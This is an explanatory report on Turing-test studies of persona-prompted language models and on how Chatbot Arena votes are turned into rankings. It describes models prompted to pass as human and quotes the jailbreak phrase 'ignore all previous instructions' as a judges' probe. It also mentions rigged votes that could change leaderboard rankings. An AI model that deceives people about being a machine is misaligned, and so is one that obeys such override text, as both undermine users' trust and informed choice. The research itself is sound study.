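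However, the persona could excuse mistakes even when the program did not mention it. Four of the six judges who called Eugene human thought it was a non-native speaker of English, and two of them also thought it was a teenager. Only one of the four had heard about Odessa. The other three presumably guessed from the broken English, which the persona gave the programmers a reason to use. The organisers had also warned the judges that the hidden humans might include children and non-native speakers, so the judges had an innocent explanation for mistakes from the start.

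The persona did not always have to be consistent. When one judge guessed that Eugene was quite a mature person, it replied that this was possibly right, and the judge decided it was an adult. It told another judge that it was a son of Rockefeller and had arrived in a limousine, and this judge also took it for an adult, and for a native speaker. These two judges can't have excused its strange answers mainly because they thought it was a Ukrainian boy. They seem to have taken the answers as jokes.

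Elbot's results also count against the idea that the boy's age and nationality fully explain Eugene's results. Elbot's persona was a robot, yet it escaped identification only two fewer times than Eugene, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It told one judge that it was honoured to be greeted by a human, and the judge still marked it as human and the man beside it as a machine. Perhaps some judges assumed that a real program would not say it was one.

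Shanahan was therefore right that the persona made the task easier, although it is hard to say by how much. Turing's rules allowed the machine to use tricks, but the persona changed what the result could show. Most of the people Eugene competed with in the published conversations were adults, and only one is described as a teenager. To test whether Eugene could pass for a 13-year-old from Odessa, the organisers would have had to compare it with real ones. To measure the effect of the persona, they could have run the same program with and without it, as researchers can now do with language models by changing the persona in the prompt.

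In RUSSOFT's *Did 'Eugene Goostman' Pass the Turing Test?* (2014), Veselov says that the program "simply imitates a human" and doesn't answer trick questions. He did not describe it as a leap forward for artificial intelligence. Warwick and Shah called the test a simple measure of a machine's ability to communicate, and they too rejected the idea that passing it requires human-level intelligence. Even their description may overstate what the test measures, since they had shown that a program could score points by saying nothing.

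## Controlled Turing tests of language models, 2023 to 2026

Researchers can change a language model's persona by editing its prompt, the written instructions it receives before a conversation, without rewriting the program. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, have run thousands of Turing tests on models prompted this way since 2023. They started with a public online game that shared several of the contests' weaknesses, then moved to controlled experiments.

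### From a public game to an experiment

Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, recruited volunteers through social media for one-to-one conversations of up to five minutes. They analysed 4,730 games, in which judges talked to people, the 1960s chatbot ELIZA, or one of many versions of OpenAI's models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Judges called GPT-4 human in 49.7 per cent of games with the most successful prompt and 6 per cent with the least successful, though the latter figure is based on only 18 games. They called real people human 66 per cent of the time.

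Jones and Bergen discarded another 2,104 games because the judge had met only programs in the previous three games. This often happened when no other person was online, and users reported that after such a run they expected the next player to be a machine too. Turing had worried about the same effect in 1952. Some of the hidden humans pretended to be AI for fun, and a few judges knew the person they were talking to. The website assigned more games to programs that were doing well than to weaker ones.

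Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, and randomly assigned them to five groups. One group played the hidden humans. The other four groups were judges who questioned GPT-4, GPT-3.5, ELIZA or a person, depending on their group, and each judge played only once. Random assignment spreads gullible and suspicious judges across the groups by chance, so a large gap between the results for GPT-4 and ELIZA is unlikely to mean that ELIZA met sharper judges. At Reading in 2008, by contrast, the three philosophers may have met harder pairs than the other judges did.

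Jones and Bergen also preregistered the study, recording their predictions and statistical tests before collecting the data. Two of the five predictions failed. GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5, and judges who said they knew more about language models were no better at spotting them. Preregistration also settles in advance what counts as a pass, whereas the organisers at the Royal Society in 2014 had several possible scores to choose from for the same 30 tests.

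Judges called GPT-4 human 54 per cent of the time, GPT-3.5 50 per cent and ELIZA 22 per cent. GPT-4 passed under the preregistered rule because its rate did not differ significantly from 50 per cent, while ELIZA's did. But judges who questioned real people called them human 67 per cent of the time, significantly more often than GPT-4's judges called it human. Judges could therefore distinguish GPT-4 from people to some extent, so the study's title overstates the result. In a one-to-one test, 50 per cent has no special meaning, because a judge who calls everyone human would give every program 100 per cent. A later version of the study, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), added a test with undergraduate judges, who called the newer GPT-4o human 77 per cent of the time and people 71 per cent.

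### The three-party test

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in Turing's 1950 format. Jones and Bergen released it as a preprint in 2025 and published it in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2026 as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. Each judge questioned a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes, then had to say which was the person. Judges who were unsure still had to choose, and could report their doubt only on a separate confidence scale.

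Under this rule, even a judge who is inclined to believe everybody has to choose which of the two is the person, so a machine that nobody can tell from a person will win about half the time. Reaching 50 per cent is harder than it sounds. According to Jones and Bergen, judges in earlier three-party tests of older language models identified the machine more than 90 per cent of the time.

The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at San Diego and 158 people from Prolific. Each played eight rounds, four as judge and four as hidden human, in random order. As judges, they met one machine from each of four groups: a control (ELIZA or GPT-4o), a model without a persona, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B with a persona, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with a persona.

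The persona prompt told the model to answer as a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. The no-persona prompt told the model little more than that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator it was human. Both prompts included the same practical information, such as the instructions given to human players and news from after the model's training.

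The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona prompt doubled the rate at which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human, from 36 to 73 per cent, and raised LLaMa's rate by 18 points. Critics of Eugene Goostman could only argue that its persona had helped. In this experiment, judges were randomly assigned to versions with or without the persona, so the prompt must account for nearly all of the difference. Because the experiment tested only one persona, it can't show whether the slang, the introversion or something else caused the increase.

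The lack of a persona probably explains much of GPT-4o's low score of 21 per cent. In the one-to-one test on undergraduates, GPT-4o had a persona, and judges called it human 77 per cent of the time. However, the formats differ too much for a direct comparison.

Jones and Bergen chose the persona and the two main models because these had done best in an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models. The best of several candidates usually does well partly by luck, as Eugene Goostman may have in 2014. But Jones and Bergen tested their choices again in new games, so luck in the exploratory study could not inflate the published figures.

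Judges took GPT-4.5 with the persona for the human in 73 per cent of its 254 games, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 67 to 78 per cent. If they had been unable to tell it from a human, the share would have been close to 50 per cent. They evidently noticed a difference between the two parties and drew the wrong conclusion from it, so reversing every verdict would have given the right answer in 73 per cent of the games.

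Jones and Bergen think that judges compare each party with a mental picture of how people and machines behave, and that GPT-4.5 fitted the picture of a person better than most of the people did. They add that the hidden humans might have done as well if they, too, had been told to act like an introverted 19-year-old. On this account, much of the 73 per cent depended on the judges' picture of current models, and judges with a more accurate one would have given different verdicts.

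### Undergraduates and Prolific workers

The undergraduates were the better judges. The published results for all six machines, added together, show that the undergraduates picked the real person in 272 of 447 games (61 per cent) and the Prolific judges in 272 of 576 (47 per cent). The gap was widest for LLaMa, at about 20 points both with and without the persona. For GPT-4.5 with the persona, the gap was small enough to be due to chance.

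Jones and Bergen suggest that common ground helped the undergraduates, since students on one campus can ask each other about the latest slang or where to have lunch. Prolific judges more often asked about emotions or tried to get the other party to say something taboo, while undergraduates asked more logic and maths questions. But the undergraduates were more accurate with all but one kind of question, so their choice of questions can't be the main reason they did better.

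The hidden humans came from the same pool as the judges, undergraduates in one group and Prolific workers in the other, so the difference in results may not be due to the judges alone. Students may be better judges, or they may be easier to recognise as human. The groups also differed in average age (21 and 39), and the prompts contained different local information. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to have each group judge conversations with members of the other.

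### Questions and reasons that went with correct verdicts

Judges made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50 per cent. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent, although Turing's sample questions included chess and arithmetic.

Judges were most accurate when they said something strange, such as a string of random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model drop its instructions, such as "ignore all previous instructions". Joseph Weintraub had recommended gibberish as a way to detect machines in 1991. Few judges tried either method in the three-party test, and those who did chose it themselves, so their accuracy may partly reflect greater skill in general.

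Questions about the weather and about human experiences were among the least useful. In the 2024 one-to-one test, by contrast, judges who asked about human experiences were right 75 per cent of the time. The formats and the models both differed, so the cause of the change is uncertain. Jones and Bergen point out that models learn from a great deal of writing about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, so such answers may be easy for them to imitate.

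When judges explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned writing style (27 per cent) or the flow of the conversation (23 per cent). Many said only that they could "just tell". Judges were most accurate when they relied on how a party handled questions (for instance, always asking one back) or on the party's ignorance of something "any AI should know".

In 1991, judges in Boston took Cynthia Clay's knowledge of Shakespeare as a sign that she was a machine. Wide knowledge was a poor sign of a machine then, when the programs knew almost nothing, but a fairly good one by 2025. A prompt can make it less reliable. The most successful prompt of 2023 described GPT-4 as bad at maths and not very knowledgeable.

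### Why some judges took ELIZA for a person

The experiments included ELIZA as a check on the judges. A model could win half its games because it imitates people well or because bored judges are clicking at random, and its score would be the same either way. If the same judges reliably reject ELIZA, they must have been paying some attention. In the three-party test, they rejected it 77 per cent of the time.

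The remaining 23 per cent seems high for a program that mostly turns a person's words into questions. Carelessness probably explains some of it, but several judges gave sensible reasons. One chose ELIZA because "they were sarcastic", and another wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude". In the 2023 public game, some judges thought ELIZA was "too bad" to be a current AI model. Jones and Bergen add that ELIZA lacks the wordiness and eagerness to help that people had come to expect of chatbots, and that it says so little that it rarely gets a fact wrong.

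These judges saw that ELIZA was a poor conversationalist and, because they expected an AI to be polite and fluent, concluded that it had to be a person. The ELIZA effect is usually put down to credulity, but they did not credit the program with understanding. Hardly anyone expected machines to be polite and fluent in 1991, when a rude or evasive reply gave no reason to rule out a program.

This makes ELIZA a less clean baseline than it appears, because sensible reasoning can lead a judge to the wrong answer. ELIZA is also easy to detect, so rejecting it shows that judges were paying attention, but not that they could detect anything subtle. GPT-4o without a persona is a better check, because it writes fluently and judges still picked the real person over it almost four times out of five. The judges could therefore recognise a recent language model writing in its usual style, but they lost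 most of that ability when GPT-4.5 was given a persona.

### Did knowing about language models help?

In the 2023 public game, judges who said they knew more about language models were more accurate, mostly because those who reported no knowledge did worse than everyone else. Neither education nor frequency of chatbot use made a detectable difference. Accuracy also rose with the number of games a judge had played, which suggests that practice helps.

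The later studies did not confirm the effect of knowledge. In the 2024 one-to-one test, age was the only trait that predicted accuracy, and older judges did slightly worse. In the three-party test, no trait predicted accuracy in both pools. Among Prolific workers, accuracy varied with gender, the number of games completed and how intelligent the judge thought AI was, but none of these mattered among undergraduates. Undergraduates who thought they had judged well generally had, but Prolific workers' confidence in their own record did not predict their accuracy.

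When researchers test many traits, one or two will usually look important by chance, so traits that matter in only one pool deserve little weight. The 2023 finding is harder to dismiss because the sample was large. But the volunteers came from social media, and the first year of ChatGPT may have been the last time that many judges knew nothing about language models. If the benefit comes from knowing something rather than nothing, the benefit would fade as everyone learned a little.

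People's ratings of their own knowledge are also a crude measure of expertise. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors...*, looked at a more specific kind of experience, frequent use of language models for writing. They hired people to read 300 non-fiction articles and say whether a person or an AI had written each one. The majority vote of five frequent users was wrong about only one article, even though some of the AI articles had been paraphrased or edited to sound more human.

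These readers had an easier task than a judge in a Turing test, because an article provides far more text than a five-minute chat, in which each side might send four short messages. A majority vote also hides individual mistakes. If five readers were each right 90 per cent of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right 99 per cent of the time. The result is still strong evidence that some people can recognise AI writing. Someone who edits a model's prose every day learns its patterns, and this familiarity may matter more than knowing how a model works. Nobody has yet tested these readers against GPT-4.5 playing an introverted teenager.

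### Judges who only read the transcript

If asking their own questions helps judges, people who only read the conversation afterwards should do worse. Two papers by largely the same team report different results on whether they do.

*GPT-4 is Judged More Human than Humans*, which circulated as a preprint in 2024 and appeared at a workshop in 2025, reports that readers were about 16 percentage points less accurate than the original judges and below chance overall. *Judging the Judges*, a 2025 conference paper by Rathi and colleagues, reports that readers performed similarly to the original judges. The readers were right 60 per cent of the time and the judges 64 per cent, a difference that chance could easily produce.

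The later result is more reliable. In the first study, the judges and the readers came from different populations, which may be why the readers did worse. For the second, Rathi and colleagues recruited both groups from the same undergraduates over the same period, alternating between the two halves of each study. The original judges scored about the same both times (65 and 64 per cent), but the readers improved, probably because they now shared a background with the people whose conversations they were reading.

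The second study's results are consistent with questioning giving judges an advantage of several points. The judges recognised AI parties 60 per cent of the time and the readers 53 per cent. The readers were slightly better with humans, at 73 per cent against 71, so they seem to have been a little more inclined to answer "human". Judges may also have made poor use of the chance to ask questions. If a judge only made small talk, a reader loses little by not being able to ask questions.

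When GPT-4o was prompted to write informally and make mistakes, readers called it human 84 per cent of the time, more often than they did real people. When it was prompted only to pass as human, the figure was 30 per cent. A persona can therefore convince people who never talk to the program, such as those who scroll past a conversation on social media.

Rathi and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the transcripts, and it was significantly less accurate than either group of humans. Like the human readers, it called the informal version of GPT-4o human more often than it did real people. A language model evidently has no special ability to recognise a copy of itself, at least when that copy has a persona.

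AI judges have done poorly with speech as well. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), nine models classified spoken dialogues and were right 45 per cent of the time on average, compared with 73 per cent for people. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63 per cent. Several models labelled almost every dialogue human, and one was heavily biased towards labelling them machine. Because the models' biases differed so much, the average is a poor guide to any one model's accuracy.

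These models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may judge better. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) can test new models as they are released, using 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's three-party study. An AI judge taking this test reads finished transcripts, so it can't choose the questions. Assessing the quality of an answer is a separate task, and a model that can't tell who wrote an answer might still notice that it is wrong.

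### Are five minutes and casual judges too easy a test?

The undergraduates in the three-party test took part for course credit, and the Prolific workers for a modest payment. Five minutes is also a short time in which to follow two conversations. A sceptic could say that GPT-4.5 fooled judges who lacked the time and motive to identify it.

Time matters less than one might expect. Jones and Bergen ran a preregistered repeat with 205 new Prolific participants, who had to keep talking for the full 15 minutes. The typical conversation ran to 22 messages, almost three times as many as before. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59 per cent of games, LLaMa in 56 per cent and ELIZA in 17 per cent.

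LLaMa's share on Prolific had been 65 per cent at five minutes, compared with 56 per cent here, so the extra time may have helped judges a little. In the five-minute games, judges who talked for longer also did better against LLaMa, which hints at the same effect. But the drop is small enough to be due to chance, and the judges still did no better than if they had guessed.

In *Cultural Competence in Context* (Otto Segersven and Pentti Henttonen, May 2026), 36 people in Finland played an untimed game in Finnish that lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Each judge sent questions to a person and to ChatGPT 5.2 and saw both answers at the same time, so judges could not use typing speed to tell them apart. The researchers preregistered a prediction that the model would fail, partly because training data contains less Finnish than English and partly because everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the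 written language. The prediction was wrong, as 17 judges correctly identified the model, 16 were wrong and three were undecided.

Colloquial Finnish, which was supposed to give the model away, misled many of the judges. One judge asked both what advice they would give their ten-year-old selves. The person recommended exercise and buying Bitcoin at 18. The model said not to stress about what other people think, left out a comma and used a casual word form roughly equivalent to "gonna". The judge took the model for the human because of the missing comma and the casual word. Judges cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human in 23 of their verdicts on individual answers, and only two of those verdicts were correct.

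Most people who signed up used language models at least monthly. They knew how chatbots write as assistants, and apparently assumed that chatbots couldn't write any other way. This may be why general familiarity with chatbots has predicted accuracy so poorly. In the Finnish game, judges did better when they relied on known weaknesses of language models, although there were only 24 such verdicts.

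The Finnish test also weakens one reservation about the American results. GPT-4.5 had usually lost without the persona prompt, and Bergen told PsyPost that models could appear human but were perhaps less able "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like" (Dolan, 2026, *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*). Segersven and Henttonen asked the model in their Finnish test to write its own prompt, and it described a Finnish student or working adult aged 18 to 35 who typed quickly on a phone, left sentences unfinished and sometimes dodged questions. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer. So at least one newer model could work out a suitable persona when asked.

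However, the Finnish test had only 36 judges, so its "pass" is less secure than it sounds. Among the 33 who reached a decision, the 95 per cent confidence interval for accuracy runs from about 35 to 67 per cent, so Finnish judges could be right two times in three. The model passed if accuracy did not differ significantly from chance, which is easier to achieve in a small study. The test also did not include ELIZA or another weak program to check whether the judges could catch a bad imitation.

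Other formats may give judges more evidence. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) put 17 people and 19 language models in mixed group conversations, where everyone, including the models, judged and was judged. People sometimes mistook models for humans, but the abstract describes human "fingerprints" as still identifiable, though not fully unambiguous. Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a language model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. The climbers presumably noticed because they had been frightened on a rock face themselves, a kind of expertise that a questionnaire about language models would not measure.

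The objection about time is therefore weak, at least for conversations of up to 15 minutes, and the objection about motivation and skill is stronger. Jones and Bergen propose recruiting experts in AI or psychology, rewarding accurate judges, and letting people practise with feedback. The judges in the three-party test never learned whether they had been right, so they could keep a mistaken idea about how machines write through all four rounds. Their results don't show how trained judges would perform, so a bank that wants to know whether its fraud staff could spot GPT-5 in a chat would have to test those staff.

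## Chatbot Arena: who votes and how votes become a ranking

Chatbot Arena started in the spring of 2023 as a student project at the University of California, Berkeley. It was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena. In *$100M in eight months*, its chief executive, Angelopoulos, says that people had cast more than 82 million votes on the site by June 2026 and that it had over 10 million visitors a month. The company sells evaluations based on this user feedback, and its customers include the laboratories whose models it ranks. Investors valued it at $3.1 billion in October 2026, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to a Chinese technology news report, IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍* (2026).

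Only some of the votes count towards the text leaderboard, which ranks models on everyday conversation. On 22 November, it ranked 427 models using 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points, seven more than Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

### From a prompt to a score

Visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and can continue the conversation with both if they can't decide. They can pick one answer, declare a tie or vote that both are bad. According to Arena's *FAQ*, people may vote as often as they like, but votes cast when the models' names are visible don't count towards the ranking.

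The site chooses which two models each voter compares. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe a method that favours pairs for which another vote is likely to add the most information. In a simulation based on real votes, it needed 4,400 votes to estimate the models' win rates as precisely as random pairing did with 6,800. They also removed conversations that mentioned names such as GPT or Anthropic, from which voters could have learned who had made a model.

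The Bradley-Terry model then turns the votes into strength scores. It assumes that the probability of A beating B is a logistic function of the difference between their strengths, θA and θB:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θA − θB))

If the strengths are equal, the probability is one half. As A's lead grows, the probability approaches 1 but never reaches it. A computer searches for the strengths that would have made the recorded votes most probable. A vote for one answer counts as two wins for its model, and a tie counts as one win and one loss for each model.

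Arena publishes the strengths on a scale like the one used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. With R for the published score, the formula becomes:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^−((RA − RB) ÷ 400))

For Gemini 4 Carbon's seven-point lead over Argon, 10^−(7 ÷ 400) is about 0.96, and 1 ÷ 1.96 is about 0.51. Carbon should therefore win about 51 of every 100 battles between them, counting each tie as half a win.

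| Lead in points | Expected wins in 100 battles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 7 (first over second, 22 November) | 51 |
| 26 (first over tenth, 22 November) | 54 |
| 100 | 64 |
| 200 | 76 |
| 400 | 91 |

In the three-party Turing test, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 per cent of games. On this scale, that would be a lead of about 173 points over the people it played against. A difference of one vote in 100 is much harder to detect. If Carbon and Argon played only each other, with no ties, it would take about 19,000 votes to have a good chance of telling a true win rate of 51 per cent from one of 50 per cent.

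The model can also predict results between competitors that have never met. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C about 76 times in 100. Arena needs these predictions because 427 chatbots form more than 90,000 possible pairs. But the predictions are right only if a single score can describe a chatbot's chances against every opponent, and voters' preferences need not be that simple. Suppose half the voters prefer A's answers in 80 per cent of battles, and the other half prefer B's just as often. A and B would then receive the same score, as if nobody had a preference. If more people from one group started voting, the scores would change even though neither chatbot had, which is a judge effect.

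A score also doesn't show whether a model's answers are good. Adding 500 points to every score would leave the predictions unchanged, so Arena has to fix the scale by giving a reference model a set score. For a long time this was Mixtral 8x7B, an old open model, at 1,114 points.

### Who votes, and on what?

A committee interviewed would-be judges for the 1991 contest in Boston. Arena's voters choose themselves, write their own prompts and don't need to know anything about the subject they ask about. By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast some 243,000 votes, according to Chiang and colleagues. English accounted for 77 per cent of the conversations and Chinese for 5 per cent. Well over 100 other languages each accounted for less than 2 per cent.

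The conversations were short, averaging 1.3 turns, so at least about 70 per cent must have consisted of a single prompt and the two answers to it. Chiang and colleagues grouped the prompts by topic and found 600 clusters, including poetry, programming, mathematics and medical questions. The largest contained about 1 per cent of the prompts. Programming was spread over many clusters, and in later slides Chiang and colleagues put it at 19 per cent of 1.5 million votes.

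Much less is known about the voters. Chiang and colleagues guessed, without survey data, that they were mainly hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models. Arena's own description is broader, including students, developers and "everyday users", but it also gives no figures. The public data identify a voter only by a scrambled code derived from an internet address. An address does not reveal a voter's age or job, and a whole office may share one.

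Some voters have far more influence than others. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied votes from 491,867 addresses between May 2023 and August 2024. In its main sample of 1.26 million votes, the most active 1 per cent of addresses cast 22 per cent of the votes.

The voters' choice of topics affects the scores too. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Meta's Llama-2-70b-chat on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97 per cent of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53 per cent on film recommendations. On Arena's scale, these results correspond to leads of about 585 and about 23 points. The judge was a version of GPT-4, which may have favoured GPT-4's answers, and 30 prompts is a small sample. Still, the gap is too large to be due to chance. If Arena's visitors had asked more about films and less about code,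 GPT-4's lead over Llama would have been smaller.

Voters write their own prompts, so they know what they wanted. Someone who asked for a short, friendly birthday message is the best judge of which message to send. But people often ask questions because they don't know the answer. A voter with a medical question may be able to tell which reply was clearer, but not which was correct, unless they look it up.

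### How well did voters agree with experts?

Chiang and colleagues tested the quality of the votes by having experts rejudge a sample of 320 battles, 160 between GPT-4-Turbo and the much weaker Llama-2-13B and 160 between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The experts, who were graduate students at Berkeley, did not know which model had written which answer. They spent three to five minutes on each battle and checked facts with a search engine.

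| GPT-4-Turbo against | Voters and expert 1 agreed | Voters and expert 2 agreed | The two experts agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

Voters agreed with an expert 73 to 83 per cent of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 79 to 90 per cent of the time. Chiang and colleagues conclude that the votes are of decent quality. They attribute most of the gap to voters who made mistakes or missed factual errors, and say the experts disagreed with each other mostly on prompts with no single right answer. On the battles with GPT-3.5-Turbo, however, expert 2 agreed with the voters more often than with expert 1.

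These percentages are less impressive than they sound, because GPT-4-Turbo won most of the battles. Expert 1 preferred it to Llama-2-13B 89 per cent of the time and to GPT-3.5-Turbo 83 per cent of the time. For expert 2, the figures were 87 and 89 per cent. A judge who always picked GPT-4-Turbo without reading the answers would have agreed with the experts at those rates, which is more often than the real voters did in all four comparisons. Turing's rule that jurors should sometimes meet a real person guards against the same problem.

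Two judges would sometimes agree even if their verdicts on particular battles were unrelated. Voters preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13B in 81 per cent of battles, and expert 1 preferred it in 89 per cent. Ignoring ties, they would have agreed about 75 per cent of the time by chance (0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106), but they actually agreed 72.8 per cent of the time. The other comparisons look better, especially the one between voters and expert 2 on the GPT-3.5-Turbo battles, where they agreed 83 per cent of the time and chance would give 71. On those same battles, the experts agreed with each other 79 per cent of the time, only a few points above the 76 per cent expected by chance.

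So the study is only modest evidence that voters can tell which answer is better in a given battle. It is stronger evidence for the ranking, because voters and experts put the same model ahead in both pairings. The voters' results were less extreme. Their 81 per cent against Llama-2-13B corresponds to a lead of about 250 points, while the experts' verdicts correspond to 330 to 370. Careless votes would have this effect, since a voter who clicks at random picks each model equally often. With enough votes, random mistakes shrink the gaps between models but don't change their order.

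A taste that many voters share does not average out in this way. If something irrelevant, such as the length or formatting of its answers, raised a model's share from 50 votes in 100 to 52, the model would gain about 14 points, twice Gemini 4 Carbon's lead in November. A check with 160 battles could not detect a shift that small. Chiang and colleagues also chose pairings in which one model was plainly stronger, so their results can't show whether voters and experts would agree on which of two closely matched models is better.

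### Two votes out of 57,477

A few votes can decide the order at the top of the ranking, where models are closely matched. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. They presented the work at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in 2026. One of their datasets, a public collection of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, contains about 1.65 billion possible pairs and far more sets of three or four, so they could not try every combination.

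Instead, they calculated the Bradley-Terry scores once from all the votes and then estimated how much the gap between two models would change without each vote. Unexpected results have the largest effect. If a strong model beats a weak one, the scores hardly move, because that result was likely, but a loss lowers the strong model's score much more. Huang and colleagues removed the votes with the largest estimated effects and recalculated the scores exactly to check that the order had changed. Any change they reported is therefore real, though a smaller set of votes might also have been enough to cause it.

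Removing two votes, or 0.003 per cent of the total, moved GPT-4-1106-preview into first place. It had been just behind GPT-4-0125-preview, a later version of the same OpenAI model. The two votes recorded its losses to the models ranked 43rd and 45th.

For a model with 5,000 votes, most of them from battles with fairly close rivals, removing one surprising defeat would raise its score by only about 0.15 points. Removing two votes can therefore reverse the order of two models only if their scores differ by a fraction of a point. With a gap that small, each model would be expected to win 50 of 100 battles against the other, to the nearest whole number. Huang and colleagues also found across their data that rankings were more fragile when scores were close.

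The percentage also makes the ranking sound more fragile than it is, because most of the 57,477 votes were about other models. On the current leaderboard, the votes removed might be an even smaller share of the total. In the week to 15 November, Gemini 4 Carbon had 4,273 votes and led by four points. Removing about 50 of its wins over equally strong opponents would have erased that lead. Those 50 wins are roughly 1 per cent of Carbon's votes but only about 0.0005 per cent of all votes on the leaderboard.

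Huang and colleagues also tested other leaderboards and, for comparison, results from professional sport.

| Dataset | Judge | Votes or matches removed to change first place | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | None (match results) | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
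| Webdev Arena (building websites) | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.2% |
| Search Arena (answers using web search) | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.2% |
| MT-bench | AI judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| ATP tennis | None (match results) | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | People (experts) | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Removing 17 of almost 110,000 basketball games changed which team ranked first, even though nobody votes on who wins a game. Two nearly equal competitors are therefore enough to make a ranking fragile, even without unreliable judges.

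The two votes removed in this test were also the ones whose loss would most affect the ranking. When Huang and colleagues instead removed 1 per cent of the Chatbot Arena votes at random, about 575 of them, the same model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. On every other leaderboard they tested, the top model stayed first in all 100.

The ranking was much sturdier on MT-bench, a set of 80 designed questions on subjects such as mathematics, reasoning and writing. Huang and colleagues think this is because the questions were carefully constructed and the human judges were experts. The expert judges can't be the whole explanation, because the ranking was also fairly sturdy when an AI judge replaced them. The questions may have helped, since a hard problem separates models better than a request for film recommendations. But MT-bench compared only six models, and GPT-4's lead over second-placed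 Claude-v1 may simply have been larger than the lead of one version of GPT-4 over another on Chatbot Arena. To find out how much the experts and the questions contributed, researchers would have to test the same closely matched models on both MT-bench and Chatbot Arena.

People can also cast votes to manipulate the ranking. Huang and colleagues cite a study in which a few hundred rigged votes, among 1.7 million, would have changed the top of the ranking. The platform's early defence compared each user's votes with other users' votes on the same pairs of models. Chiang and colleagues tested this on 25 normal users and 25 who had typed nonsense or repeated themselves endlessly. It caught 13 of the abnormal users and wrongly flagged one normal user. Someone who writes sensible prompts and always votes for the same company's models might be harder to catch.

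### Arena's case for an open crowd

LMArena argued that anonymous battles, changing prompts and a changing group of users reduce bias and reflect how people really use AI. Changing prompts address a serious weakness of fixed tests, whose questions can end up in a model's training data once they are public. The model may then score well by remembering the answers. The programmers of contest chatbots could prepare for "Are you a computer?" because so many judges asked it. Model developers can't know what the next visitor to Arena will ask, but they can study the kinds of prompts visitors usually write.

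Hiding the models' names stops people from voting for a company they admire. It also lets researchers study the voters, because the same unchanged models meet under the same conditions month after month. To find out whether voters had become harder to please, Chen and colleagues looked only at pairs in which neither model had changed. For the same pair, the share of votes rating both answers as bad rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had been judged often in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent overall.

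Harder prompts do not seem to explain this, because the share also rose on easy ones. Some individual voters became harsher over time, and people who joined later were harsher from their first vote. Chen and colleagues think that better models had raised everyone's expectations. In 1991, some judges in Boston were convinced by a program that mostly reworded their own sentences, and expectations have probably risen in a similar way since then.

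In 2024, when voters picked a winner, they chose the stronger model about as often at the end of the period as at the start. A harsher voter is equally harsh on both answers, so the choice between them can stay the same. If voters had instead marked each answer out of ten, an unchanged model would have seemed to get worse as they grew harsher. Jack Copeland similarly argued for comparing Turing's machine with a man, because a gullible judge would be fooled by both. Comparing answers corrects for voters' strictness but not for their preferences. If voters came to prefer longer answers, models that write at length would rise in the ranking.

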